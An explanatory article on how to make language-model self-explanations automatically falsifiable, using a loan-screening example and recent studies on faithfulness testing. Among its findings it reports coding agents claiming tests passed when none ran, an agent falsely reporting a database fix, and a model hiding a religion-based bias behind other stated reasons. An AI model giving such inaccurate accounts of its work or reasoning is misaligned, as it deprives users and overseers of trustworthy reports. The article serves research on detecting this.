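# Designing AI self-reports that can be automatically falsified

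## What a model's self-report is and what it means to falsify one

A self-report is any statement a language model makes about its own behaviour, reasons, knowledge or past actions. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, it nearly always produces a reason, which usually reads well even when it is false.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) gives a simple example of a false self-report. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model listed six steps, and in the last it claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan think the model was most likely imitating the many human accounts of writing in its training data.

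A self-explanation is a self-report that gives the reason for a particular output. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) use the term because the same model produces both the decision and the explanation, whereas older methods relied on a separate model or algorithm for the explanation. Most self-explanations are hard to falsify, because a false reason for a decision can look exactly like a true one. Researchers have therefore turned to forms of explanation that a program can test.

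### One loan decision, six kinds of report

Suppose a bank uses an assistant built on a language model to screen loan applications. One applicant earns $40,000 a year, owes $20,000, has held the same job for six years and missed one card payment last year. The assistant rejects the application. The bank can ask it to explain the decision in a particular format, which is the form the self-report must take. The table gives five formats for explaining the decision and a sixth kind of report, about something the assistant did.

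| Format | What the assistant writes | What should then be the case |
|---|---|---|
| Importance list | "The facts that mattered most were the income, the debt and the missed payment." | Blanking out these facts changes the answer or leaves the assistant unable to decide. Blanking out the years in the job matters much less. |
| Counterfactual claim | "I would approve at an income of $52,000." | The assistant approves the same application when only the income changes, to $52,000. |
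| Rule | "I reject when debt exceeds 40% of income." | The assistant rejects every application above that line, whoever the applicant is. |
| Confidence | "This applicant is 80% likely to default." | Of all the applicants to whom the assistant assigns 80%, about four in five default. |
| Chain of reasoning | "The applicant owes half a year's income and has missed a payment. Steady work does not outweigh this, so I reject." | Changing the debt or the payment record can change the answer, and changing a fact that the reasoning leaves out does not. The text does not fix how large a change it takes. |
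| Report of a past action | "I looked up the credit file", or, from a programming assistant, "I ran the tests." | The record of the assistant's actions contains that step. Nothing follows about its other answers. |

The counterfactual format is older than today's assistants. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed it as a way for organisations to explain automated decisions to the people affected. Its example was also a loan: an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. In general, such an explanation gives the values of certain variables that led to a decision, and other values that would have changed the decision if everything else had stayed the same. An applicant can act on the explanation or contest it without understanding the millions of variables inside the system. As Wachter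 and colleagues make clear, it describes how the decision depends on outside facts but not the system's internal logic.

Two self-report formats can agree on one case and still differ in what would falsify them. The applicant's debt is 50% of the present income and about 38% of $52,000, so the rule and the counterfactual claim are consistent at both incomes. At $45,000, the debt is about 44% of income, so the rule requires a rejection, but the counterfactual claim implies neither decision. If the assistant approves the applicant at that income, this falsifies the rule but not the counterfactual claim.

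A confidence report differs from the other formats because it is about the applicant as well as the assistant. If the assistant correctly reports an 80% chance of default, about one in five such applicants will still repay, so a single repaid loan doesn't refute the report. Rejected applicants can't default because they never receive the money, so a tester needs past loans whose outcomes the bank already knows.

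A report of past actions can be checked against a log. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes such a check for coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands on their own. The check compares an agent's final message with its command log and counts the runs in which the agent claimed passing tests but ran none. A command log is not enough to check claims about results. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent reported that it had fixed the way a program sets up its database, but the setup routine discarded every database instruction. The log of such a session could show real edits, so a tester would have to run the edited program to find the fault.

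### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating plausibility and faithfulness, two properties that researchers use to judge explanations and that are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and neither guarantees the other.

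If the loan assistant's answer actually depended on the applicant's postcode, the chain of reasoning in the table about debt and a missed payment would be unfaithful. It would still be plausible, because most loan officers would accept it without checking further. The explanation "I rejected this application because of the postcode" would be faithful, but few readers would think the postcode was a good reason to refuse a loan.

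Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found something close to this in a real model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's 2025 model, pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected the first version and approved the second. It cited the same ratio of debt to income both times, calling it an insurmountable concern in the rejection and outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. It gave religion as a reason in neither. One pair could be an accident, since models sometimes answer the same question differently. Over 2,500 applications, however, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, far beyond what chance would produce, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The effect is small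 for any one applicant, and someone who read only the reasoning would have had almost no way of noticing it.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reason given with it. The harm in the loan example is more ordinary. The applicant pays off the debt, applies again and gets the same answer, because the decision didn't depend on the debt.

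Attempts to make explanations look better can also make them less faithful. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit a text slightly so that their own classification of it would change. When the models had to name the key evidence first, their edits fell more often on the passages that human annotators had marked as important, but changed the models' classifications less often.

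It helps to keep three questions about the loan apart, because each calls for different evidence:

- Was the decision right? The bank can compare it with its lending policy, or with what similar borrowers went on to do.
- Is the explanation convincing? Loan officers or applicants can rate it.
- Does the explanation describe what drove the decision? A tester has to change the facts in the application and see how the answers move.

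*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong decision can come with a faithful explanation. If the assistant misread $40,000 as $4,000 and wrote that it rejected the application because the income was $4,000, the bank would have a bad decision but an accurate account of why the assistant made it, which would help whoever had to fix the system.

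For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to use neither human ratings nor human-supplied correct answers. They argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system worked. They also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, since an explanation is an approximation and must lose information. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs.

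### What would show a report to be false

The idea of falsification comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who used it to separate scientific theories from others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*, he admired Einstein's theory of relativity because it made risky predictions, such as the bending of light towards massive bodies, that observation could have contradicted. He could think of no human behaviour that would contradict psychoanalysis, and he considered this a weakness, although the theory's supporters saw its power to explain everything as a strength. Popper also insisted that investigators agree in advance on which observations would refute a theory, because otherwise its defenders can adjust it after each failure.

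A model's self-report is falsifiable if some observation, named in advance, would show it to be false. "I would approve at an income of $52,000" is falsifiable because a rejection at that income would contradict it. No answer to any application would contradict "I considered the application as a whole." "I would approve if the income were somewhat higher" is hardly more falsifiable, because after a rejection at $52,000, someone can always reply that the assistant meant $60,000.

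The rule also shows the asymmetry Popper described between refuting a general statement and proving one. One approved applicant with debts above 40% of income contradicts "I reject when debt exceeds 40% of income". Rejecting a thousand applicants above that threshold supports the rule but cannot prove it, since the next application might be the exception.

A report is automatically falsifiable if a program can make the decisive observation without human judgement. To test the counterfactual claim, a program changes the income in the original application to the claimed figure of $52,000, submits the application and checks the assistant's answer. The claim is false if the answer is anything other than "approve". To test the rule, the program generates applications in which debt divided by income exceeds 0.4 and looks for any that the assistant approves.

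This requirement is narrower than the one some researchers use. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines a claim about a model as verifiable if there is a method, acceptable to the intended audience, for determining whether it accurately describes the model's behaviour. Computation is one such method. A panel of experts might be another if the audience trusted them, but it would not make a claim automatically falsifiable. The advantages of requiring a computational check are that a program can repeat it on thousands of decisions and that the result does not depend on how well the claim is written.

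A person may have to interpret a report that is worded freely, so testers restrict what the model may write. Madsen and colleagues tested models on film reviews, asking for an edited review or a list of important words and adding the instruction "Do not explain the answer." Some models explained anyway, and the researchers deleted the extra text because their check could not validate it. They also limited the model's verdict on each review to "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown", which a program can compare directly.

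Free-form reasoning is hard to check this way, so researchers often have a second language model read it. Arcuschin and colleagues used one to decide whether a piece of reasoning cited religion, or any other attribute, as a reason for the decision. On 100 samples, their automated reader agreed with the human consensus 84% of the time. Such a check runs without people, but it moves part of the judgement to another model, whose mistakes affect the result.

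All these checks on explanations are behavioural tests, which use the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal activity. This limits what they can establish. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) stresses that a model explains an earlier answer in a separate computation, which might draw on whatever produced the answer or might construct a likely story from the answer alone. If the assistant does approve at $52,000, its claim about its behaviour was true, but it may have reached that claim by making a good guess about how lenders behave.

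### Why the check needs a fresh session

The tester must submit the edited application to the assistant in a new session that contains neither the first decision nor the explanation. In the old conversation, the assistant has already written that it would approve the application at an income of $52,000, so an approval there may only mean that it is repeating itself. Madsen and colleagues give this reason for using a new session. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) includes the requirement in its definition of a valid counterfactual: the prediction must change when the model evaluates the revised input in a new context window, which is the text available to the model when it answers.

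*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) ran the check with and without the earlier conversation in view, and the results differed widely. One task was to predict from a description of a person whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, then altered the descriptions to try to change its own prediction. The alterations worked 99% of the time with the conversation in view and 67% of the time without it. A tester who kept the conversation would therefore have missed nearly all the failures, which made up a third of the cases. In another task, models had to rewrite school mathematics problems so that their answer became a given number. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model succeeded 86% of the time with the conversation and 0% without it.

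A model's counterfactuals can fail more often when the old conversation stays in view. On a set of hypothetical yes-or-no decisions about people, including loan decisions, Llama 70B's counterfactuals held 90% of the time in a fresh session and only 77% with the conversation in view. One possible reason is that models tend to keep an answer they can see. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, offered it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

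In the loan example, the old conversation would contain both a rejection and a promise to approve at $52,000. Seeing the rejection could make the assistant more likely to reject again, which would make a true claim look false, while seeing the promise could make it more likely to approve, which would make a false claim look true. A tester has no simple way to correct for these effects, so it is easier to leave the old conversation out of the test.

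Only the check has to take place in a new session. The assistant can write its explanation in the conversation where it made the decision, which may even make the explanation more faithful. In experiments by Kalyvas and colleagues, explanations from a single continuous conversation were the most faithful in 12 of 20 settings. The new session should use the same instructions from the bank and the same application, with only the income changed. If the tester also rewords the instructions, the new wording might cause a different answer, and the claim about income would remain untested.

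## What makes a claim cheap to test, and what a failed test proves

The loan assistant could explain its rejection by saying "Income mattered" or "I approve this applicant from $52,000 upward." A program can test either claim. "Income mattered" will almost certainly pass, but the applicant learns almost nothing from it. The $52,000 claim gives the applicant a target, but as worded, a single rejection at $60,000 would refute it. Three properties explain the difference, and they apply to every format: how much the claim rules out, how many model calls the test needs, and whether a judge has to decide the result.

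### How much a claim rules out

Suppose a tester resubmits the rejected application at ten higher incomes, from $44,000 to $80,000 in steps of $4,000, and gets one answer, "approve" or "reject", at each. There are 1,024 possible patterns of answers. "Income mattered", if it means "some higher income would change my answer", rules out only one pattern, rejection at all ten incomes. "I would approve at $52,000" rules out half of the patterns. "I approve from $52,000 upward" rules out all but four, because it fixes the answer at every income except $44,000 and $48,000.

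These patterns are not equally likely. If a higher income never hurts an applicant, only 11 of them are possible, and an approval at $52,000 guarantees approval at every income above it. Testing one income would then settle the broader claim. Most lenders behave this way, but a tester can't assume that a language model does.

An empty claim is a report that passes its test because it rules out almost nothing. Such claims are usually vague, but they can also be precise. Madsen and colleagues asked models to black out the words in a text that mattered for a classification, and counted the explanation as faithful if the model could no longer classify what was left. They point out that a model could pass by blacking out the whole text, although they did not see this happen. The loan assistant could similarly pass by writing "I would approve at an income of $10 million." Scoring by pass rate alone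 therefore favors claims that rule out little. The tester also has to record how easily each claim could have failed, for example by counting the words the model blacked out or measuring how far the stated income is from the real one.

### Calls and judges

| Claim | What would refute it | Edited applications needed | Judge needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Income mattered." | The same answer at every income | One can be enough for a pass, but a refutation needs all of them | No |
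| "I would approve at $52,000." | A rejection at $52,000 | One | No |
| "I approve from $52,000 upward." | A rejection at any income from $52,000 | One can be enough for a refutation, but a convincing pass needs many | No |
| "I weighed the income against the steady job." | Unclear until someone decides what "weighed" implies | Depends on that decision | Yes |

A format that does well on one property tends to do badly on another. The claim that rules out the most also takes the most calls to support. A sentence in the assistant's own words may name a cause that no form would have listed, but someone then has to interpret it.

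The test itself can also create the need for a judge. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) compares existing tests and separates those that a program can score from those that require reading the explanation. One test inserts words into the input and checks whether the explanation mentions them. A program can search for the exact words, but it will miss a paraphrase. Another test damages the model's written reasoning and checks only whether the final answer changes, which doesn't require reading the explanation.

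### Why one answer is not enough

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same application can get different answers on different runs. If the assistant approves at $52,000 four times out of five, its claim to approve at that income will fail a one-call test one time in five. Requiring approval on every call makes this worse, because an assistant that approves 99% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one rejection in 100 calls. A usable claim is therefore about a rate, such as "At $52,000 I approve more often than not."

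A tester estimates a rate from a limited number of answers. If the true rate is p and the tester collects n answers, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 30 answers and a rate of one half, it is about 9 percentage points. To find out whether the income made a difference, the tester has to compare two rates, one at $40,000 and one at $52,000, and the two errors combine:

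√(0.5 × 0.5/30 + 0.5 × 0.5/30) ≈ 0.129, or about 13 percentage points.

Even if income had no effect, the two measured rates would differ by more than 25 points about one time in 20. A measured difference of 10 points is therefore very weak evidence of an effect. The next table gives the same calculation for other numbers of answers, again with both rates near one half.

| Answers per prompt | Calls for one comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference that chance exceeds about one time in 20 |
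|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 22 points | 44 points |
| 30 | 60 | 13 points | 25 points |
| 100 | 200 | 7 points | 14 points |
| 400 | 800 | 3.5 points | 7 points |
| 1,250 | 2,500 | 2 points | 4 points |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many calls. Large effects are much easier to establish, partly because the error shrinks as rates approach 0 or 100%. If the assistant approves 3 times out of 30 at $40,000 and 27 times out of 30 at $52,000, the difference is 80 points, with a standard error of about 8.

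Small effects are impractical to detect in a single application. Arcuschin and colleagues measured a 3.7-point bias towards minority religions. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size in one applicant's case, with rates near one half, a tester would need almost 2,900 answers to each version of the application. They found the bias by spreading the test over 2,500 applications, which can reveal an overall tendency but can't establish whether a claim about any one applicant is true.

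Researchers who want verdicts on single claims set two thresholds far apart and discard results that fall between them. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to explain odd model behaviours by editing prompts. With 30 answers per prompt, they counted an edit as having an effect if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 points, and as having none if it moved the rate by at most 15. With 10 answers per prompt and rates near one half, an edit that does nothing will appear to move the rate by at least 50 points about 4% of the time. With 30 answers, this happens less than once in a thousand. However, moderate effects get no verdict under these thresholds, and a behaviour that occurs only 30% of the time can never drop by 50 points. A graded score avoids the cut-off. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a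 model states the probability of a behaviour after an edit, and its reward depends on how close that number is to the rate in sampled answers.

Testing the claim "I approve from $52,000 upward" at the original income and eight others takes 270 calls, or 30 per income. Karvonen and colleagues' agents ran 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, which took 300 to 450 answers. The agent's work cost about $1.90 per behaviour, not counting the cost of running the model under study. Of this, $0.75 paid for a judge that checked whether the experiments supported the explanation. A lighter version, with 10 answers per prompt, fewer experiments and less checking, cost about $0.90. At these prices, a bank could afford to test a sample of its assistant's explanations, though perhaps not all of them.

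The alternative is to test many claims once each. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) took one answer to each input and compared explanations with behaviour over 7,000 pairs of questions. An average over so many pairs is precise even though the result for any one pair may be due to chance.

However, repeated answers to the same question can't replace answers to more questions. Thirty answers on each of 100 applications give 3,000 answers but cover only 100 applicants. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing model evaluations, warns that standard errors that account for this can be more than three times as large as those researchers usually report. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a power analysis, a calculation of whether a planned test is large enough to settle the question. For self-reports, researchers should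 do this calculation before choosing a format, since it may show that the budget is too small to settle the kind of claim the format produces.

### Does passing mean more than being consistent?

Parcalabescu and Frank object that behavioural tests measure only self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The tests compare one output with another and never examine the process that produced the answer. A model might produce its answers and its explanations by separate internal processes whose outputs happen to agree.

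To support the argument, they ran eight existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks. On one task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the share of explanations that counted as faithful for Meta's Llama 2 7B ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. With 100 examples per task, the standard error is at most 5 points, so sampling noise can't explain the gap. On the same task, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 100% on a test that plants a suggested answer in the prompt and 0% on a test that adds mistakes to the model's reasoning. GPT-2 hardly reacts to changes in its input, which scores as faithful on the first test and unfaithful on the second.

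Some disagreement between the tests is expected because they examine different things. For example, a model can ignore its written reasoning and still acknowledge a hint. The results show that no single score should be called "faithfulness". Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. They say it too measures self-consistency, although it comes closer to the model's internal workings.

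The best reply to Parcalabescu and Frank's objection is to make a narrower claim. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, and state that it is not about the model's internal computation. Under this definition, "I would approve at $52,000" is a prediction, and testing the model's outputs is the right way to check it. Mayne and colleagues go further and treat predictive value as a measure of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The objection still applies to that step, since an explanation can predict well without describing the process, but it does not apply to the narrower claim. The narrower claim is enough for an applicant who wants to know what would change the decision, but not for someone who suspects the assistant of hiding its real reason.

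### Randomness, wording and memorised knowledge

Herrewijnen and colleagues, who would rather judge explanations by their usefulness, argue that the tests fail even on their own terms. They start from three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind existing work on faithfulness:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
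- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Jacovi and Goldberg set these out without endorsing them. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models violate all three.

They object to the assumption that links identical predictions to identical reasoning, because even a single model can answer the same input differently on different runs, so one run proves little. Repeated sampling addresses this but requires the extra runs calculated above. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran existing tests three times on one task, the results differed noticeably because the models wrote different explanations each time.

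Herrewijnen and colleagues also object to the assumption about similar inputs because models are sensitive to wording, and this objection is harder to deal with. They note that removing a comma can change a model's answer, so a change that follows an edit to the income may have nothing to do with income. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. Without the paraphrases, a reader would have concluded that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

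The remedy is a control edit, which changes about as much of the text as the real edit but keeps the meaning the same. The two edits should be similar in size because rewording more of the text can change more answers. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of reworded text from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on one question about whether patients could manage at home. Repeated sampling can't replace the control. In a reanalysis of an earlier medical study, they found that 14 of 24 effects of gender and writing style exceeded the models' ordinary variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 disappeared when they used paraphrases as the comparison instead.

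A control can also be too strict. Paraphrases sometimes alter the meaning slightly, so the real edit needs a larger effect to stand out, and a null result does not prove that it has none. Yang and colleagues checked that their method could detect an obvious effect by swapping the patient's gender and asking whether the patient was male. The smaller of two Llama models changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. They also found a real gender bias in how Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, guessed professions from biographies. The bias shifted the model's probabilities but added only 0.7 percentage points to the share of changed answers. A tester who sees only the final answers could easily miss such a bias, and the developers of many closed models do not provide the probabilities.

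In the loan example, a control might reword the sentence about income and leave the figure at $40,000. If the assistant then approves as often as it does at $52,000, its claim "I would approve at $52,000" is still true, but the higher income did not cause the change in its decision.

The objection to the third assumption is that a model may ignore the input and rely on what it memorised in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite models that still label a review as positive or negative after someone removes every word that expresses a feeling. They accept that an unchanged label can count as evidence against the explanation. If a model lists the words it needed and then gives the same answer without them, its claim that it needed them was false, whatever it relied on instead.

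Memorisation is a bigger problem when a tester wants to generalise from familiar material. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) found that one small Llama model reacted unusually weakly to edited sports questions, and suggests that it may have seen the originals in training. Newly invented cases avoid this problem, but Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that artificial text can prompt refusals or contain patterns that a model can exploit. Mayne and colleagues avoid artificial edits by pairing real records from popular public datasets, but those are the datasets a model is most likely to have seen. A tester has to accept one of these risks or try both kinds of material.

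Changing one feature at a time also assumes that features affect the decision independently, so it can miss how they combine. Under the rule "I reject when debt exceeds 40% of income", for example, the effect of a higher income depends on the debt. Mayne and colleagues therefore let two records differ in up to two features.

### What a failure refutes and what a pass leaves open

If the assistant rejects the application at $52,000 in 29 of 30 fresh sessions, its claim that it would approve is false, however the model works internally. The failure is weaker evidence about the assistant's general ability to explain itself, because a different prompt or another attempt might have produced a true explanation. Madsen and colleagues call negative results less informative than positive ones for this reason, but they still treat a single failing prompt as a serious problem, because ordinary users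 won't try six wordings and compare.

A failed test is this decisive only when the claim itself specifies both the edit and the expected answer. Often the tester has to supply one of them. Le and colleagues used a language model to rate edits to written reasoning from 0 (no real change) to 3 (a change that clearly supports a different answer). In existing test sets, more than half the edits scored 0 or 1. If the answer stays the same after such an edit, the claim isn't refuted, because the edit gave the model no good reason to change its answer. A claim that specifies $52,000 avoids this problem because the tester doesn't choose the edit.

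In the test that inserts words, the tester also supplies the expectation that if the answer changes, the new explanation should mention the inserted word. An explanation that doesn't is counted as unfaithful. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that the word may have shifted the model's attention to another part of the text, which then drove the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that if the answer does not change, the test provides no evidence about faithfulness. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on whether those cases are included. If the answer changes for 50 of 1,000 inputs and 30 of those 50 explanations omit the word, the failure rate is 60% of the informative cases but 3% of all cases.

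A claim that passes one test may still fail a later one. Parcalabescu and Frank compare the tester to a police officer questioning a suspect, whose story may be consistent only because the officer has not yet asked the right question. More tests can rule out some rival explanations. Suppose one assistant applies the 40% debt rule and another approves anyone who earns at least $52,000. Both reject this applicant at $45,000 and approve at $52,000, so both pass the test of the counterfactual claim. Raising the debt to $30,000 distinguishes them, because at an income of $52,000 the first assistant now rejects the applicant and the second still approves.

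Other differences never show up in the answers. One assistant might divide debt by income and reject when the result exceeds 0.4, while another multiplies the debt by 2.5 and rejects when the result exceeds the income. They give the same answer on every possible application, so no behavioural test can reveal which procedure an assistant uses. The difference doesn't affect the applicant, but it would matter to an engineer who had to repair the procedure, and who would have to look inside the model to identify it.

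## Importance lists and counterfactual claims: running the model again on an edited input

A tester checks both importance lists and counterfactual claims by editing the input and running the model again. Unlike a counterfactual claim, an importance list doesn't specify the edit or the answer that should follow, so the tester has to decide whether to delete, black out or replace the listed facts, and what the assistant should then do. If the tester chooses poorly, an accurate list can fail the test or a useless one can pass.

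### Blacking out the words on an importance list

Madsen and colleagues solved part of this problem by wording the request so that the list became a prediction. For film reviews, they asked for the most important words "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". The test then runs as follows:

1. The model classifies a review as positive or negative.
2. The model lists the words it needed.
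3. A program replaces those words in the review with the word "REDACTED".
4. A fresh session classifies the blacked-out review. Its instructions are the same as in step 1: they warn that words may be missing, and they allow the answer "unknown".
5. The list passes if the model can no longer classify the review.

They compared this format with two others: redaction, in which the model blacks out the important words itself, and the counterfactual, in which it makes as few edits as possible to reverse the classification.

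The study covered five open models from 2023: Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size), Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. Besides film reviews, it used two sets of multiple-choice questions about short stories and a task of judging whether a passage implies a statement.

No format was reliable across all models and tasks. On film reviews, counterfactuals were the most faithful format for Llama 2, importance lists for Mistral and redaction for Falcon 40B. Llama 2 70B's counterfactuals worked only on film reviews, while its importance lists worked only on the implication task and the simpler of the two story tasks, where just a couple of words matter. Larger models usually did better, but Falcon 7B beat Falcon 40B at redaction on the simpler story task. Rewording the requests made little difference to Llama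 2 70B, so wording doesn't explain the gaps between tasks. A developer who measures a good pass rate on one task therefore can't assume it for another, even with the same model and format.

These results cover only explanations of correct classifications. Madsen and colleagues discarded the rest because a wrong classification can produce a false pass. If a model calls a positive review negative, and the tester then asks for an edit that makes the review negative, the model can return the text unchanged and pass. The exclusion makes sense for the experiment, but a bank would also want to know about explanations of wrong decisions. The tester can include those by always asking for an edit that would produce the opposite of the model's own answer.

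An earlier study shows why Madsen and colleagues settled for a plain list. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked ChatGPT to rate the importance of every word in 100 sentences from film reviews on a scale from −1 to 1. They compared these ratings with two older methods that calculate importance from the outside. The simpler one, occlusion, deletes a word and records how far the prediction moves:

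importance of a word = prediction for the full sentence − prediction without that word

The other method, LIME, deletes many random groups of words and uses a regression to estimate what each word contributed. ChatGPT's ratings did about as well as both methods on measures of faithfulness. ChatGPT produced them along with its answer, with almost no extra computation, while LIME needed an average of 183 runs and about 20 minutes per sentence.

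However, the three methods differed widely in which words they rated as important, and it isn't clear that the measures could have identified the best method. Deleting the word that a method ranked highest reversed the classification in only 7% to 18% of sentences. On average, the classification reversed only after half to nearly two-thirds of the words were deleted. ChatGPT's ratings were also coarse. An average sentence had 18 words but only about three to six different ratings, mostly round numbers such as 0.5.

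In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested newer models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The models' lists of important words largely agreed with human judgement but did not accurately reflect how the models made their decisions. Randl and colleagues describe such a list as the model's "guess" at an explanation, drawn from its training data.

A model can still pass with a guess of this kind, by listing the words a person would choose. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper on the same two formats, found that lists written by people were also fairly faithful to the models' behaviour. It also found that the models' lists matched calculated importance on objective tasks with obvious key words, but did not reliably match it on subjective tasks that require inferring what the text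 implies. Film reviews are full of obvious key words, so a pass there is weak evidence that a model knows anything particular about itself.

### How masking tests mislead

Suppose the loan assistant rejects anyone who has either too much debt or a recent missed payment. The applicant has both. A tester who blacks out one fact at a time will conclude that neither matters:

| What the application still shows | Answer |
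|---|---|
| The debt and the missed payment | Reject |
| The missed payment only | Reject |
| The debt only | Reject |
| Neither | Unknown |

Each fact is enough for a rejection, so removing only one doesn't change the decision. Blacking out the whole list at once, as Madsen and colleagues did, reveals the effect if the assistant listed both facts. If it listed only the debt, the list fails the test because the other fact still leads to a rejection. That result is correct if the assistant claimed it couldn't decide without the debt, but wrong if it claimed the debt alone was enough.

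A fact is necessary if changing it would change the answer, and sufficient if the answer would stay the same with that fact alone. In this example, both facts are sufficient and neither is necessary. A tester has to know whether a list is meant to contain necessary facts or sufficient ones, and phrases such as "mattered most" could mean either.

Models can also be wrong about sufficiency when asked directly. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten models that read both text and images. In one task, the models had to find the largest possible flow through a network, shown both as text and as a picture. They also stated what answer they would have given from each version alone. By their own account, either version would have been enough in 88.3% of cases, but when the researchers supplied one version at a time, this was true in only 54.6%. Both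 versions did contain the information needed to solve the problem, but the models failed to account for being unable to read both equally well.

Models rarely see anything like blacked-out text, so if the answer changes, the cause may be the strange text and not the loss of the words. Madsen and colleagues used a visible mark because deleting words can leave ungrammatical sentences. They argue that the marks did no harm, since Llama 2 70B's results were nearly the same whether the program or the model inserted them. But both versions contain the marks, so the comparison shows only that it matters little which one inserts them.

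The answer "unknown" also needs a control. A very cautious model might give it whenever any text is blacked out, and would then pass with any list. To rule this out, a tester can black out the same number of words that are not on the list. The pass is meaningful only if the model can still classify that version.

A model can also pass by listing every word, since removing them all destroys the answer. Adding a sufficiency test, which keeps only the listed words, doesn't help, because keeping every word preserves the answer. Only a limit on the length of the list prevents this. In one version of their experiment, Huang and colleagues limited the list to about a fifth of the words in each sentence.

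Finally, asking for an explanation can change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise this concern, and accuracy figures from Huang and colleagues support it. ChatGPT classified 92% of the sentences correctly when it gave only an answer, 88% when it answered and then rated the words, and 85% when it rated the words first. If the tester asks for an explanation with the original input but not with the edited one, the answer may change for that reason alone. The tester can avoid this by using the same classification prompt both times and requesting the explanation separately.

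### Importance lists from recent models

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured necessity and sufficiency separately in two tasks resembling work at a bank. In the first, a model read a client profile with 18 facts and recommended one of 13 financial advisers. In the second, it rated the risk of a chatbot prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice. The study used 100 profiles and 100 prompts to test three Claude models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5), Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort.

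After each decision, the model named the three factors that had influenced it most, in order, choosing from a fixed list of names. When the researchers repeated the question in the advisers task, 24% of the positions in the ranking changed. With free wording, 93% changed, partly because a paraphrase counted as a change.

For every factor, a program then calculated two scores, usually from three runs each:

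necessity = runs in which changing only this factor changes the answer ÷ all valid runs

sufficiency = runs in which keeping only this factor preserves the answer ÷ all valid runs

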